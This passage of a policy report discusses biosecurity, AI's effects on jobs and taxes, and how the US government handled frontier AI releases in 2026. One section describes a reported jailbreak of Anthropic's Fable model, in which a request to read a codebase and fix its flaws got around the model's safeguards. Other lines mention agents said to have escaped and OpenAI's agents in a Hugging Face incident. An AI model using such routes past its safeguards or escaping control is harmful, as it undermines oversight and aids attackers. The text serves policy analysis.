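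### Preparing for engineered pandemics

Guerra and her colleagues at RAND published a strategy in August 2026 for preventing AI-enabled biological attacks. Guerra explains in RAND's podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) that they planned for events at least ten times the size of the COVID-19 pandemic, which caused about 7 million confirmed deaths. The 1918 influenza pandemic was a natural disaster on that scale, killing an estimated 50 to 100 million people.

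The strategy has nine measures because any one of them could fail. In RAND's (2026) summary, three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, one expands the screening of biological products and their buyers, and two look for misuse in AI systems and share the warning signs. The other three aim to deter attacks with early warning, better ways to identify the attacker and a rapid response to outbreaks. A lone attacker might give up if a supplier refused an order, but a state could make its own materials and is more likely to be deterred by the prospect of failure or discovery.

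Some of these measures will take years to build and test. Guerra told Axios that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026), so governments may still have time.

Screening orders for synthetic DNA is among the faster measures, at least within one country. Companies that make DNA to order compare each request with a list of dangerous sequences and check who is buying. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* describes synthetic DNA as the best point at which to stop an attack, because almost every route to an engineered pandemic depends on it. The need for screening is growing as prices fall. In 2002, researchers paid $300,000 to build the poliovirus genome, and the materials would now cost less than $1,000.

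The main weakness of DNA synthesis screening is its coverage. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) found in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that many suppliers, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, have no explicit duty to screen. Lists of known threats also can't include new ones, which is one reason CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* calls for a standard screening system that uses AI. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center want the law to require suppliers to screen every order above a short length and report buyers who fail the checks to the authorities. A legislature could pass such a rule in a year or two. Getting every country with a DNA industry to do the same will take much longer, and a screening law works poorly if buyers can order from abroad.

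AI companies can watch for misuse as well. Anthropic recently disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking for help enhancing pathogens or toxins, according to War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*. But each company sees only its own customers. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* explains that activity spread across several AI models and suppliers can look harmless until the signals from all of them are combined. Combining them requires a shared system that no single company can build and laws that let competitors share customer information.

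If prevention fails, early detection is very valuable. When infections double every three days, an outbreak found two weeks sooner has infected about one twenty-fifth as many people. A detection network needs laboratories, trained staff and a record of what is normal, so a government has to build one before an outbreak begins. In 2026, the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* described a bipartisan commission's call for the United States to invest in AI-enabled disease surveillance, along with faster diagnosis and treatments.

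Vaccines would still come too late to be the only defence. CEPI, an international coalition, hopes to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new virus. If infections doubled every three days, a single infection could double 33 times in that period, exceeding the world's population. Real epidemics slow down well before that, but such rapid early growth is why people would need protection that works from the first day. Vaccine factories also have to exist beforehand. Toner suggests building capacity that can switch quickly to a new product and funding vaccines and drugs that work against whole families of viruses.

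Protective equipment has the shortest lead time if governments buy it in advance. If they don't, the wait is one of the most frustrating, because every country tries to buy the same masks at once. If a reusable respirator costs $40, equipping 20 million essential workers would cost $800 million. The respirators would also protect them in a natural pandemic, whatever the virus.

Cleaner indoor air offers similar protection but takes far longer to arrange. Ventilation and filters remove airborne germs, and some kinds of ultraviolet light disable them, without anyone having to know which germ is spreading. Owners often keep a ventilation system for 15 or 20 years, so a new building standard could take decades to reach most buildings. For that reason, cleaner air probably gains more from an early start than any other biological defence. A government that expected trouble sooner could begin with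 hospitals and the control rooms of power stations, and buy portable filters for other buildings.

These defences may also discourage an attack. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* bases a national strategy on this idea. Deterrence is more convincing for a state that wants a military advantage than for a terrorist who wants to kill indiscriminately, so it can't replace screening.

Restrictions on biological data are the most contentious part of RAND's strategy, because open data has helped researchers find new medicines. Guerra proposes producing more data but reserving the most dangerous sets for legitimate scientists. That would be reasonable if few sets were reserved and approval came quickly. If researchers had to wait six months for permission, the restriction could delay the treatments that the rest of the strategy depends on.

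### Should defensive technology come first?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, advocates speeding up technologies that favour defence, which he calls "defensive acceleration" or "d/acc". Winter and Bullock describe it as a way to avoid a future in which a closed, centralised security project builds transformative AI. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a blog post, recommends the same approach for biology under the name "differential technology development". The approach is attractive mainly because it requires very little control over anyone. A government can fund air filters without reading people's conversations with AI or deciding who may own a powerful computer.

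Many defensive tools also help attackers. A model that finds flaws for a software company can find them for a thief, and Anthropic has kept protein design out of general access in its most capable model because it could help someone develop a weapon. In the Hugging Face incident, though, the company used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do.

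Papadatos is right about hospitals, and Glasswing's backlog supports the same point. Giving defenders a tool first helps only if they can act on what it finds before attackers get something similar. This objection applies much less to respirators, clean air and secure replacements for old equipment, which give attackers almost nothing to use. Public money should go to those measures, and to the maintainers still working through thousands of reported flaws, before it goes to another model that finds more.

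## What economic preparations could be made before jobs and tax revenue are affected?

Rich countries raise much of their revenue by taxing wages, and most people of working age live on wages. If AI could do most paid work, governments would lose revenue just as more people lost their income and needed help. New taxes, benefits and public investment funds take years to set up, so some of the preparation has to start while employment still looks healthy.

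### What has happened to jobs so far

AI had not caused widespread job losses in the United States by the summer of 2026. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. Employment at the firms in those records rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. Even in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI, it rose by about 4%.

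Young workers did worse. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11% in the 40% of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Relative to the other occupations, employment in the exposed ones fell by 19%, compared with 15% in July 2025. This gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, and it is largest in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

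Nobody knows how much of this gap AI caused. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked and remains when they exclude technology firms. But it shrinks when they control for education, and some of it began before ChatGPT was released. National surveys also show a smaller gap than the payroll data.

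European evidence is similar. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that nobody can yet determine AI's total effect on employment. Youth employment in France appears to be slowing, and the first layoffs linked to AI are mainly in finance and IT. However, the French Treasury adds that some employers blame AI for cuts made for other reasons. Genre and Parpais, writing for France's central bank, report that two thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI in early 2026. Firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. An Irish government report, covered by Gizmodo, also found that employers had adjusted mainly by hiring fewer people.

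These studies are a poor guide to what an intelligence explosion would do to jobs, because they describe firms gradually adopting AI that still needs people to direct it. When demand for a skill falls suddenly, people lose their jobs because there isn't enough time for older workers to retire and younger ones to choose other careers. Still, the pattern of reduced hiring already matters for policy, because American unemployment insurance supports people who have lost a job and usually gives nothing to a graduate whom nobody hires. A government that watched only layoffs and benefit claims could miss the early stages of a much larger change.

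### The effect on tax revenue

Suppose workers receive 60% of national income and pay 25% of it in tax, while owners of capital receive 40% and pay 15%. The government then collects 21% of national income (0.60 × 25% + 0.40 × 15%). If AI reduced workers' share to 30%, the government would collect only 18%. National income would have to grow by about a sixth to restore the lost revenue, which would take about eight years at 2% a year.

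Even steady revenue would not be enough to replace lost wages. If national income grew from 100 to 117, total wages would still fall from 60 to 35, and replacing the lost 25 would cost more than the government's entire revenue of 21. If income doubled to 200, total wages would stay at 60 and revenue would rise to 36. A government could therefore afford generous support after a large boom but might struggle badly if wages fell first.

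Higher taxes on wages could not solve the problem for long. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, derive the most that a tax on labour could raise as a share of output:

maximum revenue = s / (1 + εs)

If people work 0.5% less for each 1% that tax takes off their pay, the most a tax on labour income could raise falls from 46% of output when labour's share of income is 60% to 26% when the share is 30%, and to about 5% when the share is 5%. Even these figures are unrealistic, because the first two would require tax rates of 77% and 87%.

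*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) estimates AI's effect on the US federal budget over 30 years. In its most disruptive scenario, AI adds one percentage point a year to productivity growth, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. The economy ends up 35% larger than it would otherwise have been. Federal debt ends up lower by 49% of GDP than in an official projection, in which it rises from 101% to 175% of GDP. If the richest fifth received the gains partly as wages, debt would be lower by 94% of GDP, because the government taxes wages more heavily than income from capital.

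Even the smaller improvement may be overstated. In the projections, spending on benefits and public services grows more slowly than the economy, whereas Congress has usually kept much of this spending roughly stable as a share of GDP. The scenario also unfolds over three decades, far more gradually than an intelligence explosion would.

### Better data and faster payments

The best American evidence on AI's effect on young workers comes from the private payroll company ADP. Its sample over-represents large firms and jobs exposed to AI, while official surveys either lack the necessary detail or are too small to track particular groups. A government could collect much of the missing data cheaply by asking employers to add each worker's occupation to the wage records they already file.

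In an economic policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) calls for more funding for statistical agencies and a small government unit to track AI's effects on each sector. It also wants AI companies, including itself, to report how customers use their systems. Anthropic already publishes data on the use of its Claude models, but acknowledges that one company's figures cannot give a full picture.

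Once a government knows who needs money, it also has to be able to pay them. During the pandemic, many American states ran unemployment insurance on old computer systems that could not handle the number of claims. States took months to carry out emergency extensions and made billions of dollars of improper payments. In 2020, Congress added the same $600 a week to everyone's benefit, partly because many state systems could not calculate a supplement based on each person's wage. Someone who had earned $500 a week might therefore have received $850 a week while unemployed, with $250 coming from ordinary benefits and $600 from the supplement.

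Modern benefit systems would let states process claims faster, change benefit levels quickly and check for people claiming in several states at once. They would be just as useful in an ordinary recession or another pandemic, so a government could justify them even if it doesn't expect transformative AI. Many other countries would first need a reliable way to identify and pay people, since only 52% of the world's population has any form of social protection.

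### Benefits that expand automatically

Governments could also use if-then commitments for income support, with benefits that increase when an economic indicator passes a set level. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, a summary of proposals it published in April 2026, includes cash, training and wage insurance that expand in this way. The United States has had a programme of this kind, Extended Benefits, since 1970. It provides unemployment insurance for longer when a state's unemployment is high, but it can start late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions as well.

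Anthropic bases its framework mainly on the unemployment rate. At about 5%, governments would prepare and give people a financial stake in AI's growth. At about 10%, they would expand temporary income support and retraining. If unemployment exceeded its historical peaks, they would introduce long-term income replacement and new taxes.

An unemployment threshold of 10% could be too late. If unemployment started at 4.5% and rose by half a percentage point every month, it would reach 10% after 11 months. Someone who lost their job in the first month would have used up the usual 26 weeks of benefits about four months before then.

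Even a severe shock could also fail to reach the threshold, because the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. In the most disruptive scenario modelled by Dynan and colleagues, the number of workers falls by about 6%, but the unemployment rate rises by only two percentage points. Anthropic recommends also watching wages, underemployment and labour force participation. A law that relied on several indicators would have to specify how to combine them, or officials could delay payments by arguing about it.

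A trigger based on how fast unemployment is rising would respond sooner but produce more false alarms. Suppose each of 50 states uses such a trigger for two years, giving 100 state-years, and AI causes a serious shock in ten of them. Suppose also that missing a shock does $1 billion of harm to families and local businesses. The accuracy figures in this table are invented to show the trade-off.

| Rise in unemployment that triggers support | Shocks caught, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 90 | Total cost if each false alarm costs $200 million | Total cost if each costs $50 million |
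|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 9 | 24 | $5.8 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 1 point | 8 | 9 | $3.8 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 2 points | 5 | 2 | $5.4 billion | $5.1 billion |

The most sensitive trigger is best when false alarms cost little, and the one-point trigger is best when they cost a lot, even though more than half of its alarms are false. Extra weeks of unemployment benefit go only to people who are still out of work, so a false alarm wastes relatively little money. Cash for every household costs the same whether or not the alarm is real, so it needs a stricter trigger.

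Longer benefits could also discourage people from looking for work. Dynan and colleagues cite evidence that people search harder as their benefits run out. Anthropic cites studies of the 2008 recession and the pandemic in which extended benefits had little effect on job searches. This effect is probably smaller when jobs are scarce, which is when the trigger is meant to operate.

### Wage insurance and retraining

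Many people who lose a job to technology find another one that pays less, and unemployment insurance stops once they take it. Wage insurance covers part of the difference. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme for workers displaced by foreign trade, people aged 50 and over could receive half their lost wages for up to two years. Someone who moved from a $60,000 job to a $40,000 job would have received $10,000 a year, before any cap. The programme's authorisation has lapsed, and people who lost their jobs after June 2022 cannot claim.

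American studies found that wage insurance helped people return to work sooner. It may have paid for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax receipts, though studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Officials would find it hard to prove that AI caused a particular job loss, so a programme open to everyone who is laid off would be simpler but more expensive. Wage insurance would not help people who could not find another job.

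Another option is to copy the whole trade programme for workers displaced by AI. In Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), a collection of outside proposals, Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning suggest starting at about $700 million a year and adjusting the budget as AI displaces more or fewer workers. In one of Dynan and colleagues' milder scenarios, about 3 million people are out of work because of AI at any time. The starting budget would give each of them about $233 a year, so the rule for expanding the programme would matter far more than its initial size.

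Retraining has a mixed record. Programmes that screen applicants, teach skills that local employers need and offer personal support have produced large, lasting increases in earnings. General government schemes have often done less. Workers who received training and other help through the trade programme earned more over the next ten years, but the advantage faded, possibly because technology kept changing which skills employers wanted. If AI progress accelerated sharply, a two-year course could be out of date before the student finished it. Short courses tied to actual vacancies are a safer investment, but they would not help much if AI reduced the total number of jobs.

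### Taxing an economy with less work

Korinek and Lockwood recommend moving from taxes on wages to taxes on consumption if labour loses its central role while people remain the main consumers. Owners of capital would then pay tax when they spent their gains. A consumption tax also discourages saving less than a tax on investment returns does. With a 25% consumption tax, for example, $125 buys $100 of goods today. If the money is first invested for a year at 10%, it buys $110 of goods, so the reward for saving is still 10%. A 20% tax on the return would reduce that reward to 8%.

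On its own, a consumption tax takes a larger share of income from poor people, who spend more of what they earn. Korinek and Lockwood would return the revenue as equal payments to everyone, which would make the system progressive overall. The United States would need a long time to prepare for a consumption tax, since it is the only one of the 38 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, without a national value-added tax. Replacing all its current taxes with a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5%. High rates would encourage evasion, so the country would need a good collection system.

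A tax on AI can act as a tax on consumption or investment, depending on who pays it. Korinek and Lockwood think a "token tax" on AI services could be useful as labour's share falls, if it applies only to final consumers. It would cover a household's chatbot subscription but not a drug company's use of AI to find medicines. They would generally avoid taxing chips or robots at that stage because that would discourage useful investment. Unusually high profits are a better target, because if a company would have built the same product for a smaller profit, the government can tax the excess without discouraging the work. However, it may struggle to distinguish that excess from a fair reward for taking risks.

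Consumption taxes would no longer be enough if AI systems produced most output and used much of it for their own purposes. Governments would then have to tax the capital of those systems directly. In Korinek and Lockwood's simple model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. They compare the tax to harvesting, because taking too much now leaves less to grow for later.

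Anthropic and OpenAI say they are open to some of these taxes. In a 2025 paper, Anthropic acknowledges that taxes on computing or tokens would directly reduce its revenue and profit but says they deserve serious study. In a 2026 paper, OpenAI proposes higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings, according to The Decoder. Both companies also list measures that would help their businesses. Anthropic's include faster permits for data centres and power lines, while OpenAI wants governments to expand the electricity grid and ensure that everyone has access to AI.

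In *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) points out that OpenAI published its ideas while facing stronger competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though he and Lockwood wrote their paper without input from the company. These interests don't make the proposals wrong, but a company's response to an actual bill would be better evidence of its support for a tax than a discussion paper, which commits it to very little.

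### Giving the public a share

A government could buy shares in AI companies now instead of taxing the companies later. A public wealth fund would hold the shares and use the returns to pay for services or send money to citizens. Korinek and Lockwood describe public ownership as a form of insurance because, if AI transformed the economy, the fund's value would probably rise just as tax revenue from wages fell. The fund would earn modest returns if AI disappointed.

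Anthropic proposes giving people investment accounts, with priority for those most at risk of losing work, and says the accounts must start early to have time to grow. Compound growth would not help much if transformative AI arrived soon. At 5% a year after inflation, $1,000 becomes about $2,650 in 20 years but only $1,280 in five. The better reason to start early is to buy shares before their price reflects AI's success. If AI shares rose tenfold, $1,000 invested in them beforehand would become $10,000.

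Buying shares early is difficult. Private companies held 19% of American corporate capital in recent estimates, up from 8% in 2000, so much of the gain from AI may occur before ordinary funds can buy in. Borrowing to invest would also risk public money. A government that owned a large part of an AI company would lose money whenever it slowed that company down for safety. A passive fund that invested broadly, under managers independent of AI regulators, would reduce this conflict of interest.

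Under the Windfall Clause, a 2020 proposal from researchers at the University of Oxford, companies would voluntarily sign a binding promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever reached a very high level, such as 1% of world output. A company might agree to this early because it thinks such profits are unlikely, just as rival countries might agree to share power before they know who will win.

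A windfall clause, in which a company promises to give away part of any extremely large profits, could add to taxation but could not replace it. Payments that would be large for a charity could still be small for a world without work. Suppose world output is $120 trillion, a company makes $2 trillion in profit, and it has promised 20% of any profit above 1% of world output. It would give away $160 billion, or about $19 for each person on Earth. The company could also avoid paying by reinvesting its income, unless the contract counted increases in the company's value as well as profit.

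### The cost of a basic income

A universal basic income would give everyone a regular payment, whether or not they worked. Dynan and colleagues estimate that paying every American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all current federal spending apart from defence and interest. A wealth fund that paid out 4% of its value each year would need about $125 trillion to cover this. A consumption tax would have to be roughly 25% at today's level of consumer spending, on top of existing taxes. If the economy and consumption both doubled, half that rate would be enough.

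In trials and existing programmes, unconditional cash payments have modestly to moderately reduced how much people work. Those results may not apply to a permanent national programme, because many of the payments were small or made long ago. A trial also leaves the rest of the economy almost unchanged, so it cannot show how wages or prices would respond if everyone received the money. Governments would be less worried about people working less if there were not enough jobs.

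Money may not replace everything people get from work. In an experiment in a refugee camp, paid work improved people's wellbeing more than cash alone, and two thirds of those employed were willing to keep working temporarily without pay. In a survey of 12,000 Americans about a future with very few human jobs, 39% preferred guaranteed public jobs and 31% preferred a basic income. Some of the public jobs could be in care for children and older people, which many families need but cannot afford.

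A full basic income would be expensive today, which is a good reason not to start one before AI has produced the growth to pay for it. A government could still prepare the list of recipients and the payment system now, which would also let it send smaller amounts in an emergency.

### Tax early or share later?

The main objection to acting early is that taxes could slow useful technology before it has harmed anyone. If a tax made computing more expensive, hospitals and schools would adopt AI more slowly, and some developers would move abroad. The country would lose the investment and much of the revenue it had expected. This objection is strong against a large tax on chips today but weak against modern payment systems or taxes on exceptional profits.

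Governments may also have reason to slow some uses of AI. Korinek and Lockwood summarise work by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz on steering technology towards tools that make workers more productive and away from those that replace them. When helping displaced workers through taxes and benefits is costly, a tax on robots can be worthwhile even though it makes production less efficient, because it gives companies more reason to develop tools that support workers. This works only while human labour is still valuable, because a modest tax will not persuade employers to hire people once AI can do almost everything more cheaply.

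A tax on computing is a clumsy way to steer technology, because the same model can help one worker and replace another. Removing automation's existing tax advantage might be a better first step. American businesses can immediately deduct the cost of an AI system, but the tax code restricts deductions for training workers. In Anthropic's 2025 collection, Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center, an American research centre, proposes letting businesses immediately deduct job-related training too. That would make workers relatively cheaper to keep without making AI more expensive.

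The strongest argument for making some preparations early is that workers may later lose the power to demand a share of the gains. A strike has little effect if an employer doesn't need the strikers, and the owners of AI companies could use their wealth to resist new taxes. Dynan and colleagues cite Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, who argue that political power will follow economic power, so the public needs to own capital and not just receive benefits. It would be harder to take away shares that people already own than to cut a tax, which takes only a narrow majority in Congress.

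People would still have votes, and a much richer economy could afford to be generous. Wealthy people might also support reasonable taxes to avoid harsher ones later. Past reforms also give some hope. Weinzierl (2025) points out in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* that governments created the welfare state, the modern income tax and value-added taxes in response to major economic changes, though sometimes late. But those changes took decades, during which employers and armies still needed ordinary people.

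Early measures can protect against this loss of influence even if they start small. A 1% value-added tax in the United States would raise at most about 0.7% of GDP, but it would give the country a working collection system and a rate that Congress could raise later. Congress could put part of the revenue into a broadly invested public fund, so that citizens would already own a share of the economy if their wages began to fall.

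## Could governments respond fast enough?

Governments take years to build a new tax or benefit system, but an intelligence explosion would also force them to make some decisions within weeks. Officials might have to judge whether a model was too dangerous to release, or whether a company was right that its agents had escaped. They would need experts who understood the systems, equipment for testing them, suitable legal powers and a plan they had already practised. In the summer of 2026, the US government had to make such decisions without most of these.

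### The interventions of June 2026

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Participating developers would give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified. The order ruled out any mandatory licence. An earlier version had allowed 90 days for access, according to Lawfare, but the White House cancelled its signing ceremony a few hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from technology leaders.

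The order set deadlines but provided little support for meeting them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order did not define the models it covered, left the technical roles unclear and relied on existing budgets. The Treasury was supposed to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days, but had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget.

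The government intervened seven weeks before the framework was due. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that it shut them down late that evening.

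The letter did not explain the danger in any detail. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. The method was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic says this exposed only a few minor flaws, which people already knew about and other public models could also find. The government may have known more than it told the company.

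An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog explains that export-control law was also poorly suited to the job. A Biden administration rule would have created a control category for model weights, but the Trump administration had rescinded it in May 2025.

Anthropic's models were unavailable to the public for 19 days. On 26 June, the Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, according to Fortune (2026). It lifted the remaining restrictions in time for both models to return on 1 July. DW reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. The department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

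Anthropic also added a new filter, which blocks more harmless programming requests than the old one did. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, officials might have chosen something milder than a recall had they tested the old safeguards before sending the directive.

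While the Anthropic models were still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI had been showing officials the model for a month. But it did not expect them to approve each customer or limit the launch to around 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI accepted the limits for a few weeks but objected to making them permanent, partly because they kept the model from people who defend computer systems.

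CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The model went on general release on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the release, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted".

### Fast action without a procedure

These cases show that the US government can act very quickly, but it took much longer to establish whether the danger justified the restrictions and what would be enough to end them. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that there had been "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts", according to PYMNTS. Khan is not a neutral critic, but the order of events supports him, since the restrictions came before the government had an agreed test, a definition of the models concerned or a framework for reviewing them.

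Critics on both the right and the left saw the result as licensing in practice, including the Foundation for American Innovation in *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Center for American Progress adds that the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but kept it secret. A secret procedure is better than none, but companies can't prepare for it and outside experts can't point out its mistakes.

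The interventions have a reasonable defence. Both companies' models had serious hacking abilities, the restrictions lasted less than three weeks, and a cautious government may sometimes have to act before it has proof. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, though through a transparent process set out in law. An unnecessary restriction lasting a few weeks is also much easier to correct than the release of a model that helps attackers disable a power grid.

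However, neither intervention stopped developers from using their models for internal research, which is where an intelligence explosion would begin. By Anthropic's account, the directive left the company's American staff free to use the models for research. The limits on GPT-5.6 applied to its launch, so OpenAI could keep using it internally. If research ran at ten times today's speed, a developer could make about six months' worth of progress during a 19-day dispute. By the time officials settled it, the company might already have built something far more capable.

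### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), they will review how agencies learn of AI failures and recommend ways to improve the response, including under existing powers. They have 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the government's role should be.

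By mid-October, the task force had told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December, its members met six companies that had signed a White House accord on AI: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the agreement described in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of December to monitor the safety of its models. By the end of January, the companies are to have minimum standards for internal controls and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

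These dates make the accord easier to check, but they are all deadlines for companies, and none concerns the government's own experts, tests or emergency plans. The Justice Department made one practical improvement in November, when it announced its own task force. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force will coordinate the department's AI cases and be its main contact with Clayton's group.

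A 120-day study is reasonable now but would be far too slow during an intelligence explosion. In the worked example based on Chan and colleagues' estimates, the study would last more than half the time it takes research to accelerate from two to ten times its original speed.

### Rehearsing the crisis

Governments can look for such delays by simulating a crisis. In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants play the committee of senior officials that advises the US president on national security. Someone playing the national security adviser presents a crisis, and the group discusses options its staff has prepared and recommends a response. RAND designs each crisis to be both an emergency and a sign that transformative AI may be close.

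*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first learn from American intelligence that China plans to spend $200 billion to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has reached what it considers AGI and asks for direct government support.

The participants had to judge whether China could meet its schedule and whether the American company had built what it said it had, and they could not easily check either technical claim. They also disagreed about whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Those who expected one favoured more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Many participants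 wanted to help American companies with investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving them access to classified data.

The most useful finding is that the recommendations depended heavily on questions officials could study in advance, such as what counts as AGI and how long a lead would last. American officials faced the problem of checking technical claims eight months after RAND published the report, when they had to decide how much a reported jailbreak mattered.

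Others have used the same method for different crises. For *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 participants about the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. For *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) had 15 to 20 senior officials play cabinet members in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France. Chan and colleagues want governments to simulate an intelligence explosion itself. As models, they cite RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise, published in March 2026, and a tabletop game that the AI Futures Project built around its *AI 2027* scenario.

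Exercises are poor evidence about what will happen because the organisers invent the facts, choose the players and decide when the crisis starts. Six runs are also very few. An outcome with a 61% chance in each run would still occur in all six about one time in twenty. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* reports, as a common finding of the organisation's research, that governments must develop their tools and plans long before a crisis. That is probably true, but an exercise that begins the day after AGI arrives was unlikely to suggest that officials could prepare later.

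Exercises are good at exposing practical gaps. A single exercise can reveal that two agencies each assume the other is testing a model, or that nobody knows who can authorise a call to Beijing. A government could then fix the problem, run the same scenario with different officials and see whether they reach a decision sooner. Members of Congress need practice too, since they would have to pass any emergency law. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise held for members of two House committees in July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

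### Building a government that can respond

The most obvious gap is the lack of a permanent testing office with enough staff. Winter and Bullock want Congress to establish CAISI in law, widen its mandate and give it more money. Britain's AI Security Institute receives roughly ten times as much funding, and even that seems low to them. The June order gave the National Security Agency the main role in classifying models, but CAISI tested GPT-5.6. A law could settle which office does what before the next dispute.

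A law would also last longer than an executive order. Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. That also ended a proposed rule requiring developers to report safety tests and security measures, even though Winter and Bullock estimate that only about five companies would have had to send one email every few months. But passing a law could take a year or more, and hiring staff and building secure testing facilities could take another year or two.

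Hiring may be harder than finding the money. The draft bill before Congress would give CAISI an average of $100 million a year, and 100 experts at $500,000 each in pay and overheads would take up half of that. But private pay can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude, so some researchers would still be giving up most of their income. Besides raising pay, governments need to hire faster and offer short postings that don't end a research career. Britain has made recruiting researchers from frontier developers an official performance target under two governments. The European Union also faces political pressure to balance nationalities among its staff, which makes hiring harder.

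Even a well-funded office could not employ enough specialists for every emergency. Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve corps of private-sector experts whom the government could call on when needed. It would have to vet them and settle their contracts in advance, which could take six months to a year. Many of the best candidates work for the companies they might have to investigate, and their employers would want them back during a crisis. OpenAI's experts, for example, were useful in Washington in June, but they were answering questions about their own product. The reserve should therefore include academics and independent evaluators, and nobody should assess their own employer or a direct competitor.

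Emergency plans are cheaper and faster to prepare. Chan and colleagues recommend separate plans for severe job losses, international instability and a loss of control over AI. A first version could be ready within a few months. If someone reported a jailbreak, for example, the plan might give CAISI 48 hours to reproduce the method and the developer another day to respond. Officials would then choose between closer monitoring, limited access and a full recall, and any order would expire after two weeks unless they renewed it. Such plans also need safeguards to stop officials from using an emergency to punish a company or an opponent.

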